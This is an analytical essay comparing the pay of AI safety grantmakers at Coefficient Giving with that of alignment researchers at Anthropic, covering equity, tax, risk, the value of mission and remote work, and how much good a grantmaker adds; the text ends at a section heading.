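It is understandable that funders do not match the labs, because paying in equity costs a lab less than paying the same amount in cash costs a funder. When Anthropic grants an RSU, it spends no cash. Its existing shareholders give up a small part of the company, and if the price later rises tenfold, the employee's gain comes from the stock market. A funder has to take the same amount out of money it could have given away. Coefficient could afford to pay an extra $500,000 a year to each of the 75 or so people who work on AI safety there, but that would cost $37.5 million, nearly 4% of the $1 billion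 it expects to give to the field this year.

Cash also can't offer the chance of an enormous gain. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 did well because investors later valued the company far more highly. A funder has no valuation that could rise in this way, so it could only promise sums fixed in advance.

The post on mid-career talent suggests two partial remedies. One is to raise salaries to make up for missing bonuses and equity. The other is a bonus, set as a percentage of salary, that goes to a charity the employee chooses. The second suits funders badly because a technical grantmaker already helps to direct millions of dollars, and an extra $30,000 for a charity she likes would rarely decide whether she takes the job.

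### Criticism, donors and grantees

Grantmakers find it awkward to discuss their own pay because it comes from the same charitable money as their grants. A high salary can look like self-enrichment even when it is legal. Some donors also take modest pay as a sign of sincerity, since a person who could earn twice as much elsewhere probably believes in the work.

How much this fear should count depends on who supplies the money. Longview doesn't charge the donors it advises, so it presumably has to raise money for its running costs from people who may ask what its staff earn. Coefficient gets most of its money from two donors who know the organisation well, and if they approve a salary, outside critics can do little to change it. Coefficient also advises more than two dozen other donors and expects to work with more who have deep technical backgrounds in AI. Donors like that know what labs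 pay and are unlikely to find $400,000 shocking.

Parity with grantees is a more serious reason for restraint. Funders review the budgets of the organisations they support, including salaries. A grantmaker earning $500,000 can hardly tell a research nonprofit that $250,000 is too much for its lead scientist. The funder and the nonprofit also hire from the same small group of people. If Coefficient pays much more, some of its new grantmakers will come from the organisations it funds, and their old projects will suffer.

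*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that funders give their own staff secure jobs, prestige and competitive pay, but many of their grantees can't match any of this on short grants and tight budgets. It recommends that funders ask what a grantee would need to compete with them for staff. That would mean raising pay at the grantees, whatever happens to pay at the funder.

Keeping grantees' pay in line with grantmakers' would make a pay rise for grantmakers much more expensive. Suppose half of $1 billion in annual grants goes on salaries, and grantees have to raise pay by a fifth to keep up. The extra cost is $100 million a year, several times what Coefficient would spend on its own staff. A funder might still think that worthwhile, because the labs recruit from nonprofits too, but it couldn't treat the salaries of a few dozen grantmakers as a separate and minor expense.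 Funders can choose whether to maintain this parity, but it involves more money than any other reason for restraint.

### The case for paying more

The main argument for higher pay is that the extra salary would be small compared with the grants. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says he expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year. An extra $200,000 in pay is less than 1% of that. He adds that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient already pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate, so it accepts that recruiting is worth paying for.

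However, comparing a grantmaker's pay with the money they move overstates the benefit of hiring them. If the money would otherwise be spent a year later, the new grantmaker's contribution is to spend it sooner, and perhaps better. Suppose a year's delay reduces a grant's value by a tenth. Then moving $30 million a year earlier is worth about $3 million, fifteen times the extra $200,000 in pay. If the delay reduces the value by only a hundredth, the benefit is $300,000, which barely covers a normal salary, let alone a higher one.

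Coefficient's own beliefs support the higher figure. Coefficient Giving's *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* describes transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, as plausible within one to four years. If that is right, some safety research will be worth little unless it starts soon. A funder that expected several decades of ordinary progress could reasonably spend more slowly and be more careful about salaries.

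A second difficulty is that a funder can't easily raise pay only for the people who would otherwise refuse, because it doesn't know who they are and colleagues in the same grade would expect the same rise. Giving all 75 people $200,000 more would cost $15 million a year. If each additional grantmaker is worth $3 million, minus about $450,000 in pay, then to justify that cost Coefficient would need to attract about six people who would otherwise have declined. For a technical team of ten, the same rise would cost $2 million, and one additional hire would justify it. That favours a premium for technical grantmakers over a general increase, and Coefficient had such a premium in 2025.

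Funders could also spend the money on grants. Coefficient wants every dollar it spends to do at least 2,000 times more good than the same dollar would do for a person with a $50,000 income, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Coefficient is its main funder.) By that standard, a pay rise has to do more good than the grants the same money would have funded. But in May 2026, Coefficient described people, not funding, as its biggest constraint. If it can't investigate enough good grants to use up its budget, a pay rise would mostly use money that would otherwise have stayed unspent for the time being.

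Low pay is a crude filter for commitment, because it also removes committed people with children, mortgages or relatives to support. A funder might still reasonably prefer people who have given something up to do the job, since good judgement is hard to check from outside and years may pass before anyone knows whether a grant worked. The post on mid-career talent reports that most of the outstanding people its writer has dealt with will accept less for mission-driven work, up to a point. It suggests a maximum salary cut of about 50% for similar responsibilities, before counting lost bonuses and equity, which for the most talented people are often worth more than the salary.

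Higher pay would achieve little if the people Coefficient wants are turning it down because they prefer research, since it would mostly reward people who would have come anyway. A funder could test this by publishing a much higher range for two or three technical posts and seeing who applies, which would cost less than raising everyone's salary. The promise of materially higher pay for exceptional candidates is a weaker test, because it only reaches people who aren't put off by a maximum of $234,000 for someone with three years of experience and who then ask for more.

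## One candidate, two offers: the size of the gap

Suppose the researcher with three years of experience lives in the San Francisco Bay Area and has offers to be an Associate Program Officer at Coefficient Giving or an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's advertised salaries start at $350,000. Coefficient's highest advertised salary for her grade in 2026 is $254,000, but that was for other teams, so the comparison assumes that technical grantmakers now earn as much.

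On those figures, Anthropic pays about 1.4 times as much in cash, or $96,000 more a year. Without the retirement money in Coefficient's figure, the comparison is $350,000 to $229,500, and the ratio rises to 1.5. Anthropic may contribute to her retirement too. Financial Express reports that Anthropic paid $14,000 into the retirement plan of each of its three top executives in 2025. If it did the same for her, the totals would be $364,000 and $254,000, and the ratio would again be 1.4.

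Her place in Anthropic's range matters more. At the $425,000 midpoint, the cash difference would be $171,000. The calculations below use $350,000 because three years is little experience for a range that goes up to $500,000.

### Adding equity

A simple formula turns an equity grant into yearly pay:

yearly pay = salary + (value of the grant at the start ÷ 4) × (share price at vesting ÷ share price at the grant)

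Dividing by four spreads the grant over the usual four years of vesting, and the last term adjusts it for the change in the share price. The formula suits RSUs, which recent hires are more likely to hold than options. It leaves out raises, bonuses and any later grants.

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its stock grants, so the starting value used here, $1 million or $250,000 a year, is an assumption. The closest evidence is InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries*, a page of self-reported figures last updated in April 2026. It lists a base salary of $320,000 for both a senior and a lead software engineer, plus yearly stock of $250,000 for the senior engineer and $426,404 for the lead. These figures are weak evidence because they are not for alignment researchers, the site still gives Anthropic's headcount as 500, and the senior engineer's salary and stock add up to more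 than the stated total. But they describe individual jobs, unlike the average of about $1.5 million a year that Anthropic's accounts imply for its whole workforce.

With a $1 million grant, the formula gives these results:

| Case | Equity per year | Total lab pay | Gap over $254,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired at the end of 2025; shares go from $17.66 to $83 | $1,175,000 | $1,525,000 | $1,271,000 | 6.0 |
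| Hired after the listing; shares stay flat | $250,000 | $600,000 | $346,000 | 2.4 |
| Hired after the listing; shares halve | $125,000 | $475,000 | $221,000 | 1.9 |

All three cases use the 2026 salaries, so only the equity varies. Both employers advertised lower salaries around the end of 2025, but using those would reduce the gap in the first case by only about $15,000.

The yearly gap depends heavily on the size of the grant. The next table shows the gap for four starting values. The third is close to InterviewPal's figure for a lead engineer, and the last is close to the average from the accounts.

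| Grant at the start | Hired at the end of 2025, price up 4.7 times | Hired after the listing, price flat | Hired after the listing, price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $680,000 | $220,000 | $160,000 |
| $1 million | $1.27 million | $350,000 | $220,000 |
| $1.7 million | $2.09 million | $520,000 | $310,000 |
| $6 million | $7.15 million | $1.6 million | $850,000 |

The bottom row is probably far too high for someone with three years of experience. Its first figure is especially doubtful because many of the RSUs in that average date from 2026, when the share price was already much higher than $17.66.

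### Past hires and new hires

The person hired at the end of 2025 and the person hired after the listing both accepted offers worth $600,000 a year at the time. The first now has a gap of $1.27 million because the share price rose afterwards. The effect is larger for people who joined earlier. RSUs worth $250,000 a year at the June 2025 value of $2.38 a share would be worth about $8.7 million a year at $83. The same amount granted in the summer of 2026, when a share was worth about $64, would be worth only about $324,000 a year.

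NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* gives an average of nearly $44 million per employee, but that figure mostly reflects past gains of this kind, not the size of new offers.

A new hire can't count on a similar rise. The offer price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Another increase of 4.7 times would take the company to about $7 trillion. A doubling is easier to imagine, and would widen the gap on a $1 million grant to about $600,000 a year. finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its level a year earlier. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter and told investors to expect slower growth in annualised revenue.

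The halving case is also plausible. Eight of the year's ten largest US listings closed below their offer price on the day before Anthropic listed, with an average return of -23.1%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Anthropic's own shares fell 36%, from $115.10 to $73.85, within their first seven trading sessions.

More shares are also about to reach the market. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that an oversupply could lower the share price over the following year. According to Financial Express, up to 1.7 billion shares could become eligible for sale just after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, and up to 3 billion later, no more than 180 days after the prospectus. Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million at the listing. Investors have known these dates since the prospectus came out, so the price may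 already reflect them.

The date of hire matters just as much for someone already at a lab who is considering grantmaking. If the researcher hired at the end of 2025 moves to Coefficient after a year, she gives up three-quarters of her RSUs, worth about $3.5 million at $83 a share. An outside candidate who chooses Coefficient over Anthropic gives up RSUs worth $1 million, spread over four years. Coefficient could plausibly offer the outside candidate enough extra cash to make up much of the difference, but it could hardly do the same for the researcher.

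### Tax and risk

Tax roughly halves all these gaps. The United States taxes vested RSUs as ordinary income, like salary, and at these income levels a single person in California keeps roughly half of each extra dollar after federal, state and payroll taxes. If the shares stay flat, the gap falls from $346,000 to about $170,000 a year. If they halve in value, it falls from $221,000 to about $110,000. The end-2025 hire keeps roughly $600,000 of her $1.27 million. The ratios shrink too, because the lab researcher pays a higher average rate.

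Risk only modestly reduces the value of a new hire's pay. Suppose her shares are equally likely to end up 50% above or 50% below their starting value. Her total pay is then $725,000 or $475,000 a year, and $600,000 on average. Economists often assume that people value each doubling of their income equally (logarithmic utility). If she does, the gamble is worth the same to her as a certain income of √(725,000 × 475,000), or about $587,000, so the risk lowers the value of her pay by about $13,000 a year. For a much more cautious person, the reduction might be $40,000.

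The discount is small because she has $350,000 in salary whatever happens to the shares. It grows as equity becomes a larger part of her pay. With a $6 million grant, the same calculation takes off about $160,000. The calculation leaves out the chance that a collapse in the share price would come with layoffs and she would lose her salary too, which is a real danger for someone whose job and savings both depend on one company.

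### Selling late and leaving early

Anthropic's trading rules add some delay. Mint reports that employees can set up the trading plans they will need only during a five-day window around the company's quarterly results. Many then face a 60-day wait, so someone who misses a window could hold vested shares for about five months before selling any. The delay matters more than it would with an ordinary stock because Anthropic's shares lost more than a third of their value in seven trading sessions.

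For the end-2025 hire, that fall cut the value of one year's RSUs by about $580,000, more than twice a grantmaker's annual pay. She could not have sold at the peak because none of her units had vested. A new hire with the same $250,000 a year in RSUs has far fewer units, so the same percentage fall would cost her about $90,000.

Leaving early matters most in the first year. If researchers' grants vest like the chief financial officer's, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest in monthly instalments, a researcher who leaves after eleven months gets no equity, and her advantage over the grantmaker shrinks to the $96,000 difference in cash. A one-in-five chance of leaving in the first year would reduce the expected value of that year's equity by $50,000.

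Leaving after the first year doesn't reduce the amount she has earned per year from the grant. If she resigns after two years, she keeps half of the four-year grant, which is still $250,000 a year if the share price hasn't changed, but she loses the chance of further gains on the other half. A grantmaker who leaves Coefficient after eleven months keeps all the pay she has earned.

Anthropic is also preparing a plan that would let staff spend up to 15% of their pay on company shares at a 15% discount. On a salary of $350,000, the discount would be worth at most about $9,000 a year if she could sell the shares at once, and tax rules on such plans would probably reduce that further.

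### A senior candidate

The comparison is less reliable at senior levels. Anthropic's range for alignment researchers ends at $500,000, and Coefficient's published range for Senior Program Officers ends at $319,500. At those maximums, Anthropic pays $180,500 more in cash, or about 1.6 times as much. With a $1.7 million share grant, Anthropic's offer is worth $925,000 a year if the share price stays flat, about $605,000 more than Coefficient pays. If the share price halves, the gap is about $393,000. A senior researcher hired on the same terms at the end of 2025 would be about $2.2 million a year ahead at $83 a share.

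These figures could understate or overstate the gap. Coefficient Giving describes a Senior Program Officer as someone who runs a whole program area within a larger team or leads a small one. A lab would probably pay someone with comparable responsibilities more than an individual researcher and give them a much larger equity grant. But Coefficient has offered research directors up to $416,000 and says it may pay exceptional grantmakers above its scale. If it paid a senior grantmaker $416,000, the cash gap would fall to $84,000, less than for the mid-level candidate. Including equity, the gap would still be about $509,000 if the share price stayed flat.

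### A candidate in London

In January 2026, Anthropic offered alignment researchers in London at least £250,000 (about $333,000). Coefficient has no separate London scale. It pays an Associate Program Officer $204,500 to $254,000 (about £154,000 to £191,000), depending on team and location. Coefficient's staff outside the United States receive all of this as salary, so the cash pay is directly comparable. Anthropic's minimum is 1.3 to 1.6 times as much, a difference of £59,000 to £96,000.

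A $1 million grant adds about £188,000 a year if neither the share price nor the exchange rate changes. That brings the total gap to between £247,000 and £284,000, or roughly $330,000 to $380,000, much the same as in the Bay Area. British income tax and National Insurance take 47% of pay at this level, so she also keeps about half after tax. The estimate may be low, because Anthropic has raised its San Francisco range since January and may have done the same in London.

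### A range for the gap

For a mid-level candidate in the Bay Area who starts now, a reasonable estimate of the gap is $160,000 to $520,000 a year before tax, or about $80,000 to $260,000 after tax. The low end assumes a $500,000 grant and a share price that halves, and the high end assumes a $1.7 million grant and a share price that stays flat. If the same person was hired at the end of 2025, the gap is roughly $700,000 to $2.1 million a year before tax, provided she stays until her shares vest and they are still worth $83 each.

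The new hire's figure depends most on the assumed size of the equity grant. Raising the grant from $500,000 to $1.7 million adds $300,000 a year to the gap if the share price stays flat, while halving the share price on a $1 million grant removes only $125,000 a year. If Anthropic gives mid-level researchers anything close to the $6 million average in its accounts, the gap is about $1.6 million a year even if the share price doesn't rise. A candidate with an offer can use the grant size in her letter instead of this assumption.

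## Whether mission, influence and flexibility make up the difference

A lower-paid job can still be the better one for the person who takes it. An employer that needs people to work at night has to pay them more, and the extra pay is called a compensating differential. Conversely, an employer whose work people enjoy or admire can pay less and still fill its posts.

For the researcher choosing between Coefficient and Anthropic, the two jobs are equally attractive when

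Coefficient's pay + value of its other features = Anthropic's pay + value of its other features

With a $1 million share grant and a flat share price, Anthropic pays about $600,000 a year and Coefficient pays $254,000. For grantmaking to make up the difference, she must prefer its other features to those of the lab job enough to give up $346,000 a year, a pay cut of 58%. Across plausible offers to a new hire, the cut is between 38% and 67%.

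The equation covers only her own satisfaction, not which job does more to reduce the danger from AI. How much she enjoys grantmaking may not match how good she is at it. Someone who mainly wants to do good could reasonably take a job that leaves her worse off.

### What scientists give up for science

The best evidence that researchers trade pay for the kind of work they do comes from biologists. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) surveyed people with doctorates in biology who were looking for permanent research jobs. He compared the offers each person had received, because the most able scientists tend to get both high pay and the freedom to publish, which would make a simple comparison of salaries across people misleading. His sample contained 66 people with 166 offers, 123 of which had enough detail for the salary analysis.

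Among the offers to any one person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less than jobs that didn't, though across the whole sample the two paid about the same. The 25% estimate is fragile because more than 90% of offers allowed publishing, so it depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. When Stern left out academic posts, the gap shrank and was only marginally significant.

Stern's result counts against grantmaking in one respect, because an alignment researcher at Anthropic can contribute to papers, while a grantmaker runs no experiments to write up. If the researcher values doing science as the biologists did, Coefficient would have to pay her more than a lab to make up for losing it. Coefficient pays less, so its other attractions must make up for both the lost science and the lower pay. But the study supports the broader idea that people will give up a substantial share of their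 pay for something their profession values.

### What nonprofit workers give up

Research on nonprofits addresses mission more directly. Some people accept lower wages because they believe in an organisation's work, which economists call a labour donation. Estimates of its size depend heavily on how well a study separates the employer's effect on wages from differences in the kind of people employers hire.

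*The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World* (Preston, 1989) used two national data sets and estimated that managers and professionals earned about 20% less at nonprofits than at firms, while clerical and sales workers earned about 5% less. *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?* (Leete, 2001) used 1990 census records of 4.1 million private-sector employees. It found no gap across the economy, or a slight advantage for nonprofit workers, but significant gaps within particular occupations and industries.

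The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published more recent figures in *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024). Between 1994 and 2022, nonprofit workers earned 5% to 13% more than workers at firms, but they were also older and better educated. They earned 4% to 7% less than firm workers with similar education, experience and occupations.

Even that comparison can miss differences in ability or ambition. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) addresses this by using Florida tax records to follow people who moved between firms and nonprofits. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less on average, but four-fifths of the gap came from differences between the workers. The same person earned only about 1% less at a nonprofit.

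Some people face larger penalties than that small average. Johnston and Johnston found a penalty of 13% in legal aid and 10% at the 95th percentile of earnings. They suggest that senior people may accept less pay in return for more influence over an organisation's direction, though rules against unreasonable pay could also explain the result. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) likewise found that the wage gap between Californian nonprofits and firms grew with skill.

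None of these discounts comes near 58%. Even Stern's 25% would only reduce a $600,000 package to $450,000, almost $200,000 more than Coefficient pays. But averages across whole industries are a poor guide to what the most committed people would give up. Pay depends on what it takes to attract the last person an employer needs. A hospital that needs hundreds of nurses must offer enough to attract people with ordinary commitment, whereas Coefficient needs only a handful of technical grantmakers and could in principle hire the few who care most. It has nevertheless closed hiring rounds with fewer people than it wanted, so its whole offer evidently doesn't attract enough people who meet its standard.

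### A mission the lab shares

Belief in AI safety offsets some of the pay gap only if a candidate thinks grantmaking serves that cause better than lab work does. A corporate lawyer who moves to legal aid gains a mission that the old job lacked. A researcher choosing between a grantmaker and a lab's safety team would work on safety in either job, and Anthropic asks applicants for its safety jobs to care about the effects of AI. If she would give up $100,000 a year to work on AI safety at either employer, that willingness gives her no reason to accept less from the grantmaker than from the lab. Studies of nonprofit pay may therefore overstate how much mission helps Coefficient compete with a lab's safety team.

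Someone who thinks frontier labs increase the danger by racing to build more capable systems may refuse a lab job at any salary. Her alternatives are then nonprofits, universities and other funders, none of which can offer equity in a frontier lab, so the gap with lab pay hardly affects her choice. For someone who thinks safety research matters most inside the companies that build the systems, the mission is another reason, besides pay, to choose a lab.

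### The value of working remotely

Coefficient Giving is more flexible than Anthropic about where people work. In its May 2026 hiring round, it offered remote work in many countries and promised to pay for a workspace outside the home for anyone who needed one. Some teams still preferred certain locations. For example, the team that handles urgent AI projects wanted people in the Bay Area, though it would consider other places. In March 2026, Anthropic expected all staff to spend at least 25% of their time in an office, and more in some roles. It preferred alignment researchers to live in the Bay Area, but offered flexible hours.

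A hiring experiment gives a rough idea of what this difference is worth. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) worked with a national call centre that was recruiting staff. About 7,000 job-seekers took part, according to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Applicants chose between a conventional office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home. The two jobs differed in pay by 25 cents to $5 an hour, so the researchers could work out how much pay people would give up for each arrangement.

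On average, applicants would give up 8% of their wages for the option of working from home, while most would give up nothing for flexible scheduling. A quarter of applicants would give up at least 14% to work from home, according to Equitable Growth's *Are employees willing to forgo pay for better work schedules?* In an earlier version of the study, Mas and Pallais (2016) reported that women, particularly those with young children, valued working from home more. Applicants would give up 20% to avoid schedules set by the employer at short notice, but neither of the jobs compared here seems to work that way.

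For the researcher on $350,000, the option of working entirely outside the office is worth $28,000 (8% of salary) to $49,000 (14%) a year. Anthropic's office minimum already lets some staff work elsewhere for up to three-quarters of their time. If the benefit is proportional, removing the last quarter is worth only about $7,000 to $12,000 a year.

It won't be proportional for everyone. If she wants to live far from any Anthropic office, perhaps because her partner works in another city, having to go in about one day a week is almost as bad as having to go in five. Remote work could then be worth far more to her than 14% of her salary. Call-centre applicants may also value remote work differently from people who earn several hundred thousand dollars a year.

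Other benefits probably make less difference. Coefficient recommends four weeks of holiday a year and offers four months of fully paid family leave. Anthropic describes its holiday and parental leave as generous but gives no figures. Coefficient's pace may not be gentler, either. In May it told applicants that it had begun an internal project to help staff work with "substantially more speed, ambition, and urgency".

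### Giving up research

Before joining Coefficient's technical team, Jake Mendel did mathematical research, working at odd hours on whatever interested him. Now he has a manager and many tasks that other people need him to finish. He doesn't expect to publish a paper in the foreseeable future, but he says he enjoys the job more than he thought he would.

Another grantmaker, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team, joined because it was the only AI safety job available at the time, the colleagues seemed impressive, and they needed to pay rent. They had no lab offer to turn down, so the job did not have to make up for lower pay. They came to see grantmaking as unusually valuable work, and left Coefficient in 2026 for another funder.

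Both gave these accounts while encouraging other people to apply. People who disliked grantmaking and went back to research have less reason to write about it, so the published accounts are probably more favourable than the average experience.

Even so, the former governance grantmaker listed several drawbacks. A grantmaker rarely has six months to study one question and has to rely on other people's judgement in many areas. Good grants also bring less public credit than good papers, since much of the work happens out of sight. Creating new projects can be frustrating because nobody defines the task in advance. A donor's preferences sometimes rule out a grant the grantmaker thinks is good.

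A technical grantmaker also risks losing some of her research skills. She will still read papers and question researchers, but she won't train models or fix failed experiments every day, and machine learning methods change quickly. This could make it harder to return to a lab. If two years of grantmaking reduced her chance of getting a lab job by 20 percentage points, and that job paid $346,000 a year more than her alternative, she would lose an expected $69,000 or so for each later year she would have spent there. Her knowledge of the field and its people might make up for some of this, especially if she wanted to lead a research group.

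Grantmakers may also wait years to find out whether they were right. In 2019 Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Nobody could have confirmed in 2019 that the grant would turn out so well. A lab researcher can also spend years on a question, but she learns much sooner from individual experiments whether an idea works.

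Power over money also complicates grantmakers' relationships. Friends and former colleagues become possible applicants, and a badly worded email from a grantmaker can carry more weight than intended. Some people try to mislead funders, although the former governance grantmaker found this much less of a problem than expected. Turning people down is hard, particularly when a proposal seems good but nobody has time to investigate it.

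### How much difference a grantmaker makes

Coefficient's main argument for the job is the influence it offers. In May 2026 it told applicants that each grantmaker on its catastrophic-risk teams was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and that many moved over $50 million in their first year. In the same hiring round, Luke Muehlhauser forecast more than $30 million for a new AI grantmaker's first year and thought over $100 million plausible.

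The figures are consistent, since the first is a minimum for an average that includes biosecurity and the second is a forecast for AI alone. They also fit the size of the field. In March 2026, the former governance grantmaker made a quick, low-confidence estimate that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. If they direct $1 billion between them, that averages $17 million to $33 million each. Coefficient's technical safety team was above that range in 2025, when, according to Mendel, it made over $140 million in grants, or about $47 million for each of its three grantmakers.

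Money moved is only a starting point, because much of it would have reached good projects anyway. A better measure is

grantmaker's contribution = money moved × improvement in value per dollar over the counterfactual

The counterfactual is whatever would have happened to the money without her. Another grantmaker might have recommended it to different projects, or it might have stayed unspent for a year. The formula gives her contribution as an equivalent sum of ordinary grants:

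| Money moved in a year | 1% improvement | 10% improvement | 30% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| $30 million | $300,000 | $3 million | $9 million |
| $50 million | $500,000 | $5 million | $15 million |

If she makes $30 million in grants 10% more effective, hiring her does as much good as adding $3 million to the field's grant budget. At 1%, her contribution is worth $300,000, only a little more than her $254,000 in pay. The percentage can also be negative, because a persuasive grantmaker with poor judgement could do harm with $30 million. Some critics consider Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI a serious mistake in hindsight.

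Two of Mendel's grants show how much the percentage can vary. He and Matt MacDermott recommended $70 million for Redwood Research, and Mendel's half alone would meet Muehlhauser's forecast for the first year. But Redwood was already well known, and another grantmaker might well have renewed its funding, perhaps for a smaller amount or a few months later, so the improvement on most of that money could be small.

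The other grant began when a researcher, Jason Gross, asked for $10,000 for the computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something larger and eventually recommended $1 million for him and Rajashree Agrawal. They founded Theorem, a company that uses formal methods to check software, and later raised money from investors. The founders say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. Mendel's influence here was large, but the grant was only about 3% of $30 million. He also chose to describe this success, and recruiters seldom mention grants that led nowhere.

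A year's grants are likely to include both kinds. Suppose a grantmaker moves $25 million in renewals, improving their value by 1%, and $5 million to projects she helped create, improving the value of that money by 50%. Her contribution is $250,000 plus $2.5 million, or $2.75 million. More than 90% of it comes from the projects she helped create, which received a sixth of the money. If she tried to maximise money moved, she would spend her time on the renewals and contribute far less.

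Mendel's evidence for a high percentage is that the technical team roughly tripled its staff and its grants in a year, and the team believes that quality per dollar didn't fall. A colleague adds that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This suggests that a specialist can help a team make grants in areas that its existing staff can't assess. But the team was judging its own work. Coefficient was also willing to spend more that year, so the extra staff may not have caused all of the growth.

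A part-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund questioned the claim that money goes unspent without more grantmakers. He named five established organisations that he thought could put another $10 million to good use, and asked why Coefficient didn't fund them. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why such organisations can have unmet needs. Some want to depend less on Coefficient, and others could use more money, but not well enough to meet its standard. Sometimes an organisation has only recently become able to spend more, or is waiting for someone to investigate its next grant.

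Another grantmaker would help only with the last two. If most of the money is unspent because staff lack the time to grant it, the improvement from hiring her could easily be 10% or more. But if most of the remaining opportunities fall below Coefficient's standard, she would have to find or create better ones, which takes far more work per dollar.

### The alternative contribution at a lab

Lab researchers influence AI safety without making grants. Anthropic's alignment team runs experiments for the company's safety policy, studies models for worrying behaviour before release, and works with outside evaluators. It also helps prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. A finding about an unreleased model could change how the company trains or releases it. Grantmakers at outside funders don't have that kind of access, but they can fund independent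 research that puts pressure on several labs at once.

The researcher's power is limited as well. She is one member of a large team, and executives can overrule her advice. The company would probably have hired someone else if she had declined, so her contribution, like a grantmaker's, is what she adds beyond what a replacement would have. There is even less public evidence on this than there is for grantmaking. Anthropic's job notice describes what the team does but gives no estimate of what one more researcher adds.

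For a rough comparison with invented numbers, suppose a year of her research at Anthropic is worth $2 million in grants, mainly because she can work with unreleased models, and her replacement would be 80% as good. She then adds $400,000 a year. As a grantmaker moving $30 million a year, she would match that by improving the value of those grants by only 1.3%. If Anthropic couldn't replace her, she would add the full $2 million there, and would need to improve the grants by nearly 7% to match it. An exceptional researcher whose work was worth $9 million and who had no replacement would need to improve them by 30%.

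On these assumptions, many capable but replaceable researchers would do more good as grantmakers, provided they can improve grants by several per cent. An improvement of that size is plausible for someone who knows a neglected technical area well, but much less certain for a good researcher with ordinary judgement about people and organisations.

Whether the extra good makes up for the lower pay depends on her priorities. If she improves $30 million in grants by 10% and gives up a $400,000 contribution at the lab, she does $2.6 million more good a year as a grantmaker. The move costs her about $170,000 a year after tax. Leaving aside how much she enjoys each job, it is worthwhile if she values a dollar of good AI safety grants at 7 cents or more of her own spending. With a 30% improvement, the threshold is 2 cents. With a 1% improvement, she would earn much less and do less good than at the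 lab.

Before giving up a lab offer, she could test her judgement by working as a part-time evaluator for a funder such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She would learn how well she assesses existing proposals, but less about whether she could find a gap in the field and a founder to fill it.

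## Who takes grantmaking posts, who declines them and who decides instead

Coefficient says it can't hire as many grantmakers as it wants. If low pay is the reason, higher salaries would bring more technical specialists into decisions about AI safety money. If the reason is a very high hiring standard, or researchers' dislike of the work, higher salaries would help less. The evidence is patchy because funders publish job adverts but seldom report who turned down the jobs or why.

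### The technical team after its hiring round

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grantmakers and was trying to hire several more, at three grades. Coefficient told applicants that it had too few staff to investigate all the promising proposals it received. It planned a paid work test in December and January, interviews around the start of February and offers later that month.

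The table draws on Coefficient Giving's profiles of some of the staff who have joined since: *Max Nadeau*, *Jake Mendel*, *Matt MacDermott*, *Aidan Ewart* and *Erin Robertson*.

| Grantmaker | Title | Joined | Previous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Nadeau | Associate Program Officer | October 2023 | Interpretability research; training programmes for new researchers |
| Jake Mendel | Senior Program Officer, on another AI team | November 2024 | Research scientist at Apollo Research |
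| Matt MacDermott | Associate Program Officer | January 2026 | Research scientist at LawZero |
| Aidan Ewart | Senior Program Associate | January 2026 | Anthropic Fellow; undergraduate |
| Erin Robertson | Associate Program Officer | May 2026 | Founder and co-director of Arcadia Impact, a charity that trains researchers |

MacDermott and Ewart started before the round's interviews were due to finish, so Coefficient probably hired them some other way. Robertson is the only grantmaker in the table whose start date fits an offer made in February, so the round may have produced a single hire, although others could have joined without being listed. Nothing in the profiles suggests that Coefficient filled the Senior Program Officer post from outside.

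Mendel has probably changed teams. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advert for trainee grantmakers, lists him as a Program Officer on the technical team, but his own profile lists him at a higher grade on Short Timelines Special Projects, a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years. The advert also lists the technical team's chief of staff, Ben Bateman, who arrived only in May 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ben Bateman*. The technical team has at least four grantmakers, or five if Mendel still works for it, plus Bateman and an operations associate. It has grown since November 2025 but is still very small for the money it handles.

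None of the five came straight from a permanent job at a frontier lab. Ewart came closest, through Anthropic's fellowship, a temporary research post. The pattern looks similar on the team Mendel seems to have joined. Coefficient Giving's *Ben Goldhaber* describes a Program Officer who worked at Google early in his career but came to Coefficient from AI safety nonprofits. For someone leaving a nonprofit or a university, Coefficient's pay may not be a cut. One would expect much the same backgrounds whether the pay gap kept lab researchers away or they simply preferred research, so the profiles can't show which explanation is right.

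### A shortage with 1,500 applicants

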